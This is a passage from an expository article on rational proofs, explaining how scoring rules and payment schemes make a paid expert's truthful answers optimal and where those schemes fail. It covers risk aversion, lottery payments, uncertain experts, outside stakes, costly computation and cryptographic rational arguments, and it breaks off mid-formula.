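In general, a circuit of depth d takes d rounds and a budget of order n^(2d), where n is the length of the problem. The budget is polynomial in n if d is fixed. Azar notes that the scheme also works if d grows with n, but then the budget is no longer polynomial.

The expert can send single bits instead of announcing the numbers. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which he sends one bit for each gate on a random path from the output down to an input. The principal reads a 1 as a forecast of t/m and a 0 as a forecast of (t − 1)/m. In the election, "won" counts as a forecast of 51 percent and "lost" as a forecast of 50 percent. "Won" is the closer forecast if the true share is 51 percent or more, and "lost" is closer if it is 50 percent or less. Under the Brier rule the closer forecast earns more on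 average, even if neither is accurate, so the expert reports the right result. The wrong bit lowers his average payment by at least 2/m² before scaling, as much as an error of one in the count would.

Inasawa and Yasunaga mainly ask whether the principal will follow the scheme. She is supposed to choose each gate's input at random, but she may prefer a choice that costs her less. In their example, she can go to either of two gates with four inputs each. The first needs two 1s and has none, and the second needs one 1 and has four. She pays an honest expert 15/8 if she goes to the first gate but only 7/8 if she goes to the second, because his bit for the second gate counts as a 25 percent forecast of a certain event. If some wires from the output gate lead straight to an input of the circuit, she can also save money by following one of them, which ends the scheme early.

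Their remedy is for both parties to make the random choice together. The expert commits to a secret number, the principal announces her own, and the sum determines the input. If they do this gate by gate, neither can control the path. To use fewer rounds, Inasawa and Yasunaga let the principal send all her numbers in one message. The expert then reveals his secret numbers and reports the results of all the gates below the output.

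This shortened version doesn't work for circuits with more than one layer. The expert now knows the whole path before he reports most of its gates, so he can match each report to the sample bit that determines its payment. In the election, he would see which ballot the path leads to and report the district as won exactly if that voter chose the candidate. Suppose the candidate gets 51 votes in each of 51 districts and none elsewhere. She wins the election with only 26 percent of all votes. An expert who plans to copy the ballot expects a sample bit of 1 only 26 percent of the time, so his best first report is that she lost.

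Uniform TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no questions that threshold circuits can answer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. "Uniform" means that a very short computation can find how any given gate is connected. Azar proves that these are exactly the questions that a principal can settle in logarithmic time with a fixed number of rounds, messages of logarithmic length and a polynomial budget. A threshold circuit can answer any question that such a principal can settle because there are only polynomially many possible messages and coin sequences, so the circuit can average the payments over all coin sequences and pick the best message. For d rounds, it needs a depth of order d². According to *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, the class includes integer division and the multiplication of a long list of numbers, and the principal can settle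 the same questions if the expert sends only a fixed number of bits in total.

### Checking one step of a long computation

With longer messages, the principal can buy the result of any polynomial-time computation in a single round, although she has only logarithmic time herself. Such a computation corresponds to a circuit of polynomially many "and", "or" and "not" gates, with no limit on the number of layers. Azar has the expert state the output of every gate. The principal picks one gate at random and checks whether its claimed output follows from the claimed outputs of the gates that feed it. For an input of the circuit, she checks whether the claimed value matches the actual bit of the problem. She pays 1,000 dollars if the check succeeds and nothing if it fails.

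Checking one random gate of a circuit is like auditing a spreadsheet by recalculating one random cell. If the final result is wrong, either an input is wrong or some cell doesn't follow from the cells it refers to, so at least one cell would fail the check. In a circuit with a million gates, a single false step may be caught only one time in a million. With a budget of $1,000, the lie then costs the expert a tenth of a cent on average. Raising the average penalty to one dollar would take a budget of a million dollars.

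This payment needs no scoring rule, because every gate is either consistent or not. When the principal combines several questions, an honest expert earns exactly 1,000 dollars whatever the circuit's inputs are, so he has no reason to change those inputs by lying about an earlier answer.

The scheme requires the principal to be able to find the inputs of a given gate quickly. If she can only test whether two given gates are connected, she draws three gates at random and pays nothing unless two of them feed the third. The expert still does best by answering truthfully, but with a million gates, only about one draw in 10¹² finds such a triple, so the average penalty for an untruthful message shrinks in proportion.

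### Two payments for satisfiability

Suppose the principal wants to know whether any guest list meets all of a hundred conditions, each concerning three guests. With the fixed prices of 1, 1/2 and 0, she would have to check the expert's list against every condition, which she can't do in logarithmic time. In Azar's scheme, she asks the expert for the list that meets the most conditions and the number k of conditions it meets. The answer is yes if k is 100 and no otherwise.

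For the first payment, the principal picks a condition at random and pays 1,000 dollars if the list meets it. Each additional condition that the list meets raises the average payment by 10 dollars, so the expert looks for the list that meets the most conditions.

The second payment is for the number. She picks another condition at random and uses it as the sample bit for a forecast of k/100. She scores this forecast by the Brier rule, with payments between 0 and 2 dollars. For any given list, the expert then does best to report the true number.

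The second payment again gives the expert a reason to submit a worse list, but he would lose more on the first payment than he could gain on the second. If the best list meets 90 conditions, an expert who submits it and reports this honestly earns 1.82 dollars on average from the second payment. Submitting a list that meets none and reporting zero would earn him 2 dollars, which is 18 cents more, but he would lose 900 dollars on the first payment. Even a list that meets one condition fewer than the best would lose him 10 dollars, more than the second payment could ever make up.

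The penalty for a false number is small. If the best list meets 99 conditions and the expert claims 100, he loses 0.02 cents out of a possible 1,002 dollars. The principal could raise the maximum second payment to just under 10 dollars before it outweighed the reward for meeting a single condition, and the lie would then cost the expert a tenth of a cent. For m conditions, a one-dollar penalty requires a budget of about m³ dollars, or a million dollars in this example.

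### Many NP questions in one message

Azar puts the two schemes together to settle any question that a polynomial-time computation could settle with parallel queries to an NP oracle. A principal with logarithmic time can neither work out the list of NP questions nor draw the conclusion from the answers, so she pays the expert for these steps too. In one message he sends

- a filled-in circuit that works out the questions, each translated into a formula,
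- his best assignment and its number of satisfied clauses for every formula, and
- a second filled-in circuit that derives the conclusion from his answers.

The expert could gain by misstating the questions, because an honest expert earns more on some formulas than on others. The payments for the formulas must therefore be scaled down until they total less than the smallest loss from a false gate in the first circuit. The payments for the second circuit don't need scaling, because an honest expert earns the same from it whatever the answers are.

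Suppose the first circuit has a million gates and produces a hundred formulas of a hundred clauses each. A false gate costs the expert a tenth of a cent on average, but the payments for the formulas could total 100,200 dollars, so the principal has to divide those payments by about a hundred million. A miscounted clause then costs the expert about 2 × 10⁻¹² dollars. Raising that penalty to one dollar requires a budget of roughly 10¹⁵ dollars, even though the budget grows only polynomially with the length of the problem.

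Azar also proves the converse, that a polynomial-time computation with parallel NP queries can solve any problem a principal can solve in logarithmic time with one round, a polynomial-length message and a polynomial budget. The proof follows the one for MA queries, but NP queries are enough because the principal tosses so few coins.

It is unclear whether more rounds would let a principal with a polynomial budget solve problems at higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Azar says that in the schemes for the counting hierarchy and for threshold circuits, the principal's coin flips decide which case or gate the next question is about, so the expert can't get a more profitable question by lying. He doesn't know whether anything similar is possible for questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every".

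## When telling the truth is the expert's best strategy

In the count scheme, an expert who reports the fraction q instead of the true fraction p loses 2(q − p)² on average. He therefore does best to report p, provided that five things are true:

- He wants the highest average payment and doesn't mind how much the payment varies.
- He knows p.
- Apart from his pay, he gains nothing from what the principal believes.
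- He can't predict which assignment she will draw.
- He trusts her to draw it fairly and to pay what the rule prescribes.

Azar and Micali assume that Arthur, the principal, is honest, and that Merlin, the expert, has unlimited computing power and cares only about his expected reward. Real principals and experts may differ on any of these points.

### Experts who dislike risk

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which states how much an amount of money is worth to somebody. Suppose an expert's utility is the square root of his payment in dollars, so that four dollars are worth only twice as much to him as one. He then chooses q to maximise

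$$
p\sqrt{4q-2q^2} + (1-p)\sqrt{2-2q^2}.
$$

Setting the derivative to zero and squaring gives the condition

$$
p^2(1-q)^3(1+q) = (1-p)^2\,q^3(2-q).
$$

If p is 0.375, the solution is q ≈ 0.4055. With twenty guests and 393,216 lists that work, he would report about 425,200.

In this example, a risk-averse expert overstates the count because the two possible payments differ by 2 − 4q, which shrinks as q approaches one half. Overstating reduces the difference from 50 cents to 38 cents and lowers his average payment by only a fifth of a cent. An expert who likes risk understates the count instead. If his utility is the square of the payment, his best report is 3p − 1, which is 0.125 here.

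The expert may still tell the truth when there are few possible answers. For the three-variable formula with 3 solutions, the expert with square-root utility would report a fraction of 0.4055 if it could report any fraction. It reports 3 out of 8, the true answer, because the next possible answer, 4 out of 8, is too far from 0.4055.

Paying small amounts may not solve the problem, even though few people worry about losing 50 cents. The penalty for a small error is so slight that even a faint dislike of risk can outweigh it. Suppose an expert already owns 10,000 dollars and his utility is the square root of his total wealth. With twenty guests and 50 cents at risk, he overstates the count by six lists. He reports the exact count only if the largest payment is below about 16 cents, and each additional guest halves this limit.

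A majority verdict is usually still correct despite such errors, because a risk-averse expert moves his report towards one half but not past it. In other yes-or-no schemes, risk aversion can more easily change the answer. In Azar's scheme for MA questions, the expert earns 1/2 for saying "no", while a good certificate may earn him 1 with a probability of only two thirds. An expert with square-root utility values the sure half at 0.707 and the certificate at only 0.667, so he says "no" even though he has proof that the answer is yes.

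### Paying with lottery tickets

The principal can keep the expert's attitude to risk from affecting his report by offering a single prize and letting the score determine his chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2009) describe such a lottery in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The expert reports q, and the principal observes the sample bit b. The principal then draws a number K at random between 0 and 1, and the expert wins the prize if (q − b)² is less than K.

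If b is 1, he wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q². If b is 0, he wins with probability 1 − q². These are the payments of the count scheme divided by two. His overall chance of winning is therefore

$$
1 - p + p^2 - (q-p)^2,
$$

which is highest if he reports p. An expert who prefers winning the prize to not winning it wants this chance to be as high as possible, whatever his attitude to risk and however rich he is.

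For the three-variable formula, the principal can draw K as a whole number from 1 to 64, with each unit standing for 1/64. If the expert reports 3, he wins with any number above 25 (39 of the 64) if the drawn guest list works, and with any number above 9 (55 of the 64) if it doesn't. His overall chance of winning is 49/64, compared with 48/64 if he reports 4. For a formula with n variables, the principal needs 2n extra coin tosses to get the odds exactly right.

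A principal who wants only a yes or no needs fewer coin tosses. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh replace any payment between 0 and 1 with a chance of winning 1, equal to the original payment rounded up to a multiple of a small fraction. If a wrong answer originally reduced the expert's average payment by at least 1/10, five extra tosses are enough. The rounding raises the average payment for a wrong answer by at most 1/32, so he still loses at least 0.06875. In general, a guaranteed loss of 1/γ shrinks to no less than 1/(2γ). (Their lemma gives the new utility gap as γ/2, but by their definition it should be 2γ.) They introduced the conversion to compare payments with interactive proofs, where the principal accepts or rejects, but it also makes the expert's attitude to risk irrelevant.

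Hossain and Okui trace the use of lottery tickets in experimental economics to Roth and Malouf, who suggested in 1979 that experimenters should pay people in chances of winning a prize. In 1987, Allen proposed a lottery for eliciting the probability of an event, and Hossain and Okui's rule for single events is equivalent to his. Hossain and Okui extended it to means, medians and whole distributions, and showed that it also works for some people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they judge probabilities correctly.

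Whether people respond as the theory predicts is less certain. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that lottery tickets did not make their subjects neutral towards risk, and that money worked much better. However, when Hossain and Okui told subjects the true odds of an event, the subjects reported its probability more accurately under the lottery than under the quadratic rule paid in money. Their reports of a mean were about equally accurate under both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result for probabilities in an experiment where each person used only one of the rules. But Danz and colleagues found problems with the lottery, which a University of Bonn course on eliciting beliefs covers. The course also distinguishes what a rule makes optimal in theory from what people do under it.

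### Experts who are unsure

An expert may have only a rough idea of the count. If he assigns probabilities to different values of p, his expected payment is the average of 2 − 2p + 4pq − 2q² over those values. Since p appears only to the first power, he can replace it by his mean estimate m:

$$
2 - 2m + 4mq - 2q^2 .
$$

This is highest at q = m, so he reports his mean estimate, rounded to a whole number of assignments.

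The expert's mean may be a count that he knows is wrong. Suppose no two of three particular guests can share a room, so they must occupy all three rooms. Swapping the rooms turns each allowed arrangement into five others, so the number of arrangements is a multiple of 6. An expert who thinks that 0 and 6 are equally likely does best to report 3. The principal can tell that this answer is impossible if she notices the symmetry, but in most problems she has no such clue.

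The mean can also mislead her about whether a majority of guest lists work. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 60 percent chance that 51 percent of all guest lists work, and a 40 percent chance that only 10 percent do. He believes that a majority probably work, but his mean estimate is 34.6 percent, so he reports a count below half. The yes-or-no scheme has the same flaw, because he expects to earn 0.346 for "yes" and 0.654 for "no", so he answers "no".

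The principal can detect the expert's doubt by drawing a second random list. She asks him for the chance that the first list works and the chance that both do, and pays a Brier score for each forecast. An expert who knows p reports p and p². The unsure expert in the example reports 0.346 and 0.160. The square of 0.346 is 0.120, so she can see that he is uncertain. The difference between 0.160 and 0.120 is the variance of his estimate. If he hid his doubt by reporting 0.120, he would lose 2 × 0.040², or about a third of a cent, on payments of up to two dollars each.

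### Experts who know nothing

The extra question reveals when an expert is unsure, but he still gets paid. Someone who knows nothing about the formula can say that half of all assignments satisfy it and collect 1.5, whatever the value of the sample bit. An expert who knows the count earns only 2(p − 1/2)² more on average, which is 1/32 for the three-variable formula.

If the principal charged everyone an entry fee of 1.5, an ignorant expert could still take part without risking a loss. If she charged more, an expert who knew that p was close to one half would lose money and stay away. This is an example of a general problem that Olszewski and Sandroni identified in 2007. If a contract guarantees every informed expert a positive payoff, an uninformed one also has a strategy that guarantees him a positive payoff. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011)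 starts from this problem.

Babaioff and colleagues show that a principal can avoid this if she knows that certain distributions are impossible. Roughly, the possible distributions must have a gap between them, so that a mixture of two can be impossible. Suppose the host knows that either at most 40 percent or at least 60 percent of her guest lists work. She can then charge a fee of 1.51. An informed expert earns at least 1.52 on average and makes a profit, while an ignorant one can't guarantee himself an average above 1.5, so he risks a loss.

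The fee keeps out experts who have done nothing, but those who pay it may still not know the count. Anyone can draw 200 random lists, report the share that work, and still make a profit, because the error in this estimate lowers the average payment by at most 0.0025.

Researchers have also studied whether a test can expose self-declared experts. A forecaster announces the chance of rain every day, and after a finite number of days the test passes or fails him. The test must be very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can probably pass any such test by making some random choices, whatever the weather, but his theorem doesn't limit how much computation this may take.

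Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that this computation can be enormous. In one of their tests, the wet and dry days encode a number, followed by what may be its prime factors. The test fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and he gave them a probability below some small threshold ε after seeing the number. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails with a probability below ε. One who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε, even if he knows nothing about the weather. He could therefore factor the number by drawing factors from his own forecasts about 1/ε times and checking each draw. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography relies on this.

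A second test uses the messages of an interactive proof instead of the factors. A forecaster who doesn't know the weather's probabilities can pass this test on every sequence only if they can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes counting the solutions of a formula.

These results bear on the question that Azar and Micali left open, whether a principal can tell an expert with enough computing power from one without. But they don't supply a payment that does this for the count scheme, because both tests depend on sequences that contain a correct solution in a form the tester can check. A single sample bit contains no such solution. The principal could check the count through an interactive proof, but then she wouldn't need a scoring rule.

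### Stakes in a false answer

Suppose the host will book the garden if more than half of her guest lists work, which would earn the expert's family 100 dollars in rent. Exactly half work, so she would book the hall if he told the truth. If he overstates the count by one, he loses about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² dollars of his pay, and his family gains 100 dollars.

An expert who gains V from a false answer that lowers his average pay by L will lie whenever V is greater than L. The smallest possible L is the budget times the reward gap, so a lie can be profitable if V is larger than that. Even for a question with the large reward gap of 1/2, the host would need a budget of more than 200 dollars to outweigh the 100-dollar rent.

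With payments between 0 and 2 dollars, misreporting the fraction costs the expert 2(q − p)², so he will shift his report by up to

$$
|q-p| = \sqrt{V/2}.
$$

A stake of two cents is enough to move it by 10 percentage points, and one of 50 cents moves it by 50.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, derives a limit of the same form for a problem in AI regulation. A company wants a certificate for an AI system and has to declare how often the system will face each kind of task. Auditors test it on the declared mixture, so the company can improve its chances by overstating the share of easy tasks. The regulator later observes the actual tasks and charges a fine of λ times a quadratic score. If the certificate is worth V, the declared mixture can be at most √(V/λ) away from the true one, where the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Halving this limit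 takes a fine four times as large.

deVadoss also proves that no finite fine makes the company completely honest if its chance of certification varies smoothly with the declaration. A small misstatement of size ε brings a gain proportional to ε but a fine proportional only to ε², so the gain is larger when ε is small enough.

A count differs from such a mixture because the expert can't misstate it by less than one. Suppose his outside gain rises steadily with the number he reports and reaches one dollar if he claims that all 1,048,576 lists work. Overstating the count by one then gains him about a millionth of a dollar. If the principal scales up the Brier rule until its largest payment exceeds about 1.05 million dollars, even this smallest lie costs him more than it gains him. If the whole dollar depends on a single list, as it does at the threshold for booking the garden, the largest payment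 must exceed a trillion dollars.

### Compensating the expert

If the principal knows what the expert stands to gain from her decision, she can deduct it from his pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) gives the example of a company's strategy chief who asks the head of a division how well a new product will sell. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product, so he has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier's compensation rules pay the expert a proper score minus the value to him of the decision that follows. His total gain from the payment and the decision is then the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

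The host can pay her expert the Brier score for the count, plus 100 dollars if she decides against his interest by booking the hall instead of the garden. Counting any rent his family earns, he then gains the score plus 100 dollars in either case, which is at least as much as his family could have earned in rent without his help. If she instead paid the score and subtracted 100 dollars whenever she booked the garden, he would owe her at least about 98 dollars each time and would refuse to take part.

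She doesn't have to tell him in advance which counts lead to which decision, as long as she promises to correct for whatever decision she makes and he can later verify what it was. Keeping the decision rule secret without such a correction only weakens his temptation to lie, because he can still guess the threshold.

Often the principal knows the stakes only roughly. If she knows each of them to within δ dollars, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Boutilier shows that this bound falls to δ if she takes every estimate from the same relative point of its range, such as the midpoint. The remaining lies do limited harm to a decision maker, because they change her decision only if the true forecast is close to her threshold, where the two options are almost equally good for her. Boutilier therefore recommends payments that penalise errors most steeply near the threshold. This limit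 on the harm does not apply to a principal who wants the exact count for its own sake.

Boutilier also suggests making the decision partly random, so that the expert's stake no longer jumps at the threshold. He says a steep enough penalty would then make experts truthful. By deVadoss's argument, this can only be approximately true if reports vary continuously and the penalty is quadratic for small errors. It can be exactly true for whole-number counts.

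### Predictable coins

An expert who foresees the draw can match his report to it, and even a slight bias in the coins can lead him to report the wrong count. For example, with twenty guests, 524,288 lists satisfy a formula that requires only that Alice comes. If the principal decides whether Alice is on the random list with a coin that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, the sample bit is 1 with probability 50.1 percent. An expert who knows about the coin reports 525,337, which is 1,049 too many.

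If the tosses are independent and the bias is constant, she can correct for it by tossing the coin twice for each guest. She puts the guest on the list if she gets heads then tails, leaves the guest off if she gets tails then heads, and tosses twice again if both results are the same. Heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, whatever the bias.

Computers usually generate random numbers by a fixed calculation from a short starting value. An expert with unlimited computing power could exploit any regularity in these numbers, so the theory requires truly random ones.

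### Principals who want to pay little

Once the expert has answered, the principal wants to pay him as little as possible. Suppose he truthfully reports that 300 of the 1,048,576 lists work. The rule pays him almost 2 dollars if the drawn list fails and about a tenth of a cent if it works. The principal could save nearly the whole payment by privately drawing lists until one works, which would take about 3,500 draws on average, and showing him only that one.

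If the expert expects her to do this, he no longer has a reason to be truthful. He expects to receive the smaller of 4q − 2q² and 2 − 2q², which peaks at 1.5 when q is one half. An expert who distrusts her completely therefore reports a count equal to half of all assignments, whatever the true count.

Inasawa and Yasunaga call a scheme fully rational if neither party can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from it, assuming that both have limited computing power. The joint random choices that they use for threshold circuits also fit the count scheme:

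1. The expert sends the count together with a commitment to a secret string of n random bits.
2. The principal announces her own n random bits.
3. The expert reveals his string, and she pays him nothing if it doesn't match the commitment.
4. They add the two strings bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and use the result as the random assignment.

As long as either the expert or the principal chooses at random and the other can't adapt to that choice, every assignment is equally likely. With the lottery payment, they must also draw K this way, because otherwise the principal would choose a low K.

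Inasawa and Yasunaga's commitments rely on a function that is hard to invert. An expert with unlimited computing power could open such a commitment in more than one way, so he could choose his string after seeing the principal's. With such an expert, the principal needs a commitment that has only one valid opening and hides the string from her only because her computing power is limited.

Tossing coins jointly doesn't stop the payer from refusing to pay, so she can deposit the largest possible payment with a third party before the expert answers. The amount owed depends only on the formula, the reported count and the random draws, so the third party can calculate it in polynomial time without knowing whether the count is right.

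## Experts whose computation is costly or limited

An expert who already knows the count loses money by reporting anything else. If he still has to compute it, he may prefer to skip the work. Azar imagines an expert who pays one dollar for every step of his computation. This expert does better to send a default answer, such as 0, unless the extra reward for the right answer exceeds the cost of computing it.

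Write C for the cost of computing the answer. An honest expert takes part only if his expected payment covers C. He does the work only if

$$
E[\text{payment for the right answer}] - C \;>\; E[\text{payment for the best cheap guess}].
$$

With payments between 0 and 2 dollars, the count scheme easily meets the participation condition, because an honest expert makes a profit whenever the computation costs him less than 1.50 dollars. The effort condition is much harder to meet, because an expert can earn 1.50 dollars without any work by saying "half".

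For the three-variable formula, computing the count raises the average payment by only about three cents, from 48/32 to 49/32 of a dollar. An expert for whom the computation costs more than that will skip it and answer "half".

The expert doesn't know beforehand that the count is 3, so he has to weigh the cost against what he expects to gain. Suppose his mean estimate of the true fraction is m, and the variance of his belief is v. If he reports m without computing anything, he earns 2 − 2m + 2m² on average. If he computes p first, he earns the average of 2 − 2p + 2p², which is

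$$
2 - 2m + 2m^2 + 2v .
$$

Computing the answer is worth exactly twice the variance of the expert's belief. He gains about 21 cents from computing if he thinks all nine possible counts are equally likely, but only about 6 cents if he thinks each of the eight lists independently has an even chance of working. Each additional variable halves the gain in the second case and doubles the number of lists to try.

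### Stopping before the work is done

The expert can also do most of the computation and guess the rest. Suppose an assistant counts the acceptances among 10,000 reply cards, which costs him one cent per card, and the host pays him by the Brier rule on one random card. He has two cards left, and each is equally likely to be an acceptance or a refusal. If he assumes that exactly one is an acceptance, he is right half the time and off by one otherwise. With payments of up to two dollars, this guess lowers his expected payment by 10⁻⁸ dollars and saves him two cents. The largest payment must exceed four million dollars before it is worth his while to look at the last two cards, although counting all 10,000 costs him only 100 dollars.

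Azar goes further and asks that the difference in payment between a right and a wrong answer exceed the cost of the whole computation. Here that would take a maximum payment of ten billion dollars, which is more than the host needs to offer, because the assistant can't save 100 dollars and still be off by only one card.

A large reward gap doesn't guarantee effort either. When a working guest list exists, the gap under the fixed prices of 1, 1/2 and 0 is 1/2, but an expert who says "none" without searching still collects 1/2. If he thinks that one formula in ten has a solution, searching raises his expected payment from 0.50 to 0.55 of the budget. A search that costs him one dollar is worthwhile only if the budget is above 20 dollars. With a smaller budget, he will answer "none" for every formula.

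Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (2024), also count the cost of giving a dishonest answer. They require the honest payment, minus the costs of searching for the answer and taking part, to exceed the dishonest payment minus the cost of taking part dishonestly. Some people lack the resources for the search, and the principal would rather they stayed away. Campanelli and colleagues suggest making participation laborious, for instance by having everyone try random strings until they find one whose hash starts with enough zeros. But honest experts must do this work too, so the principal has to pay them more.

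### Many problems and limited time

Even an expert who spends nothing on computation has limited time. In *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (2015), Campanelli and Gennaro pointed out that such an expert may earn more by giving many quick wrong answers than by giving a few correct ones.

Suppose the expert needs a minute to count the solutions of a formula like the three-variable one and a second to say "half". In an hour, he can earn about 92 dollars by giving 60 right answers, or 5,400 dollars by saying "half" 3,600 times. A right answer pays more than saying "half" for the same formula, but it takes 60 times as long.

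Campanelli and Gennaro call a scheme sequentially composable if the time that one honest answer takes can never earn more when the expert spends it on several dishonest ones. When all problems have the same honest payment R and the same honest cost C, a dishonest strategy with average payment R̃ and cost C̃ must satisfy

$$
\frac{\tilde R}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\tilde C}{C}.
$$

"Half" earns 48/49 of the honest payment, so it would have to take 98 percent of the honest time.

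The count scheme fails this test even if the principal charges an entry fee of 1.50 dollars, so that an expert who answers "half" makes no profit. Suppose there are twenty guests and 60 percent of all lists satisfy the formula. An honest expert makes a profit of 2 cents. An expert who tries 200 random lists and reports the share that satisfy the formula makes 1.76 cents on average. That is 88 percent of the honest expert's profit, for less than a thousandth of the work of trying every list.

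Payments that fall to zero when a check fails are more promising, because an expert who guesses is then not guaranteed any income. According to Campanelli and colleagues, Campanelli and Gennaro built schemes that a principal can use repeatedly, for circuits of limited depth and for computations with limited memory. In the circuit scheme, the expert states the output and the two values that feed the last gate. The principal confirms that these two values give the output, picks one of them at random and asks which two values feed that one. She continues down to the inputs, which she looks up herself, and pays a fixed sum if everything fits. If a gate's stated value is false, either the gate fails the check at once or at least one of the stated values that feed it is also false. With d layers, she therefore catches a false output with a probability of at least 1/2ᵈ.

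A single pass of this check fails to satisfy the inequality for some circuits. Suppose the circuit adds 1,024 numbers in pairs, which takes 1,023 additions in ten layers. A lazy expert can name any total and invent values that add up to it until the principal reaches a gate that covers only four numbers. He then adds the first two, reports that sum truthfully and assigns the remainder to the other pair. Half the time, she follows the true sum and finds nothing wrong. He therefore earns half the honest payment on average for doing one addition and one subtraction.

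The person paying can require twenty separate passes and pay only if all of them succeed. This shortcut then works about once in a million attempts, and an expert who wants better odds has to add up more of the numbers truthfully.

### Experts with limited computing power

A real expert has limited computing power, which helps the principal because she can use codes he can't break. Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald introduced rational arguments for such experts in 2014. A rational proof requires that no strategy earn more than honesty, but a rational argument requires this only for strategies that such an expert can carry out.

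The definition has three conditions:

1. An honest expert leads the principal to the right answer.
2. No feasible strategy earns more than honesty, except by an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the problem's length.
3. A strategy that leads to a wrong answer with more than a tiny probability must lower the expert's average payment by at least an inverse power of the length.

The second condition allows for an expert who happens to guess a secret key. The third accounts for lazy experts by guaranteeing a reward gap that shrinks only polynomially, so a polynomial budget can outweigh the cost of a polynomial computation.

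Guo and colleagues use cryptography to shorten the conversation. In a scheme with many rounds, the principal normally has to reveal her choices one at a time, because the expert must not know her later choices when he gives his earlier answers. Private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from another person's table without revealing which entry, lets her send all her choices at once. For each round, the expert prepares a table with his answer to every possible sequence of choices up to that point, and she fetches one entry from each table. An expert who could break the cryptography would see her choices and could fit his answers to them.

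The first scheme covers NC¹, the problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers is proportional to log n. The principal's running time is a fixed power of log n. The scheme doesn't extend to much deeper circuits because the reward gap becomes too small.

### Paying for a single step of a proof

In 2016, Guo and colleagues extended the method to NC, where the number of layers may be any fixed power of log n, and then to P, which contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. For NC they started from an interactive proof by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The principal in that proof does little work until the last step, when she must calculate one number from the entire input. Guo and colleagues instead have her pay the expert for this number, which is a sum of very many terms that are each easy to compute.

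The payment for a sum generalises the count scheme. Suppose 1,000 guests each promise to bring between 0 and 9 bottles, and the host wants the total. She draws one guest's card. If it promises 4 bottles, she makes the sample bit 1 with a probability of 4/10, and she treats the other numbers in the same way. The bit is then 1 with a probability of the total divided by 10,000, and she pays the expert by the Brier rule for his report of the total. An error of one bottle costs him 10⁻⁸ of the budget, as much as an error of one among 10,000 reply cards. (In the interactive proof, sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the simplest case, the expert reports the full sum and the principal takes the remainder herself.)

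She pays nothing if the expert fails the interactive proof, and the payment for the sum if he passes. An expert who has claimed a false result can rarely pass with the true sum, so he usually has to lie about the sum as well. If a false claim survives the original proof with probability s, and the payment for the sum has a reward gap of Δ, the combined scheme has a gap of at least

$$
\Delta\,(1-s).
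$$

In the proof for NC, s is 1/2, so the combination at worst halves the gap.

The construction for all of P needed a proof in which a verifier questions several experts separately. A single expert plays all the parts and receives each question under its own encryption. The encryption must be fully homomorphic, so that he can compute an encrypted answer from the encrypted question without reading either. It must also withstand attackers with far more than polynomial time. The reward gap is again at least an inverse power of the problem's length.

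### A construction from existing proof systems

Campanelli and colleagues consider the 2016 scheme for P too inefficient to use. They build their own scheme from the short cryptographic proofs that blockchains already use, and call it the first practical rational argument for P.

These proofs describe a computation by polynomials, and the principal asks the expert for their values at random points. Some of the polynomials contain the expert's intermediate results, which the principal doesn't have. The expert sends a cryptographic commitment to these polynomials and proves that each value he gives matches it. Other polynomials describe the program and the input, which are public. The principal could evaluate these herself, but she would have to read all of the data. In Campanelli and colleagues' scheme, the expert states the values of the public polynomials, and the principal runs the random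 check for circuits described above instead of requiring a cryptographic proof of them. If he passes all the cryptographic checks, she pays him the smallest of the payments that the separate evaluations earn.

The table compares the resources needed for an input of length n and a computation with T steps. All of them also grow with the security level.

| | Guo and colleagues, 2016 | Campanelli and colleagues |
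|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 2 | proportional to log n |
| Total length of messages | a power of log n | proportional to log n |
| Expert's time | a power of T | proportional to T log T |
| Principal's time | a power of log n | proportional to log n |

These are growth rates, and Campanelli and colleagues give no running times for an implementation, so their claim of practicality rests on the efficiency of the components. They do cite one estimate of how much time the principal could save. With Groth16, a widely used proof system, the part of the check that depends on the input can take a thousand times as long as the rest when the input has about a million entries.

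The penalties are still small. One pass of the circuit check has a reward gap of roughly 1/T, about as small as that of Azar's check of one random gate. With r passes, the gap rises to

$$
1-\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)^r .
$$

Campanelli and colleagues propose running enough passes to reach a gap of one over the cube root of T, the number of steps. They put this gap at about 5 percent for a million steps, but it is about 1 percent. A $1 penalty then requires a budget of about $100 instead of $1 million, but the principal has to run about 10,000 passes.

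### When the cost lies in learning the inputs

*Computational principal-agent problems* (Azar and Micali, 2018) studies a case where data are costly to obtain but calculating with them is free for both the principal and the expert. The principal wants the value of a function of n numbers between 0 and 1. She knows how likely the possible values are, but not the actual values, and the expert can learn any of them at lower cost than she can. The paper's examples are physical experiments that the expert can run more cheaply and a company's private database.

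Their first theorem covers functions that are sums of bounded terms, each of which depends on a single input. The principal can get the function's exact value in one message by learning just one input herself, and she can set the payments so that the expert learns whatever he needs and still covers his costs.

Suppose a host wants to know how much wine is left in three barrels. Each may be anywhere between empty (0) and full (1), with every level equally likely and independent of the others. The expert can inspect a barrel for one dollar, while it would cost her five. He reports a total z. She picks one barrel at random, measures its level x and pays him

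$$
A - 120\Big(\frac z3 - x\Big)^2
$$

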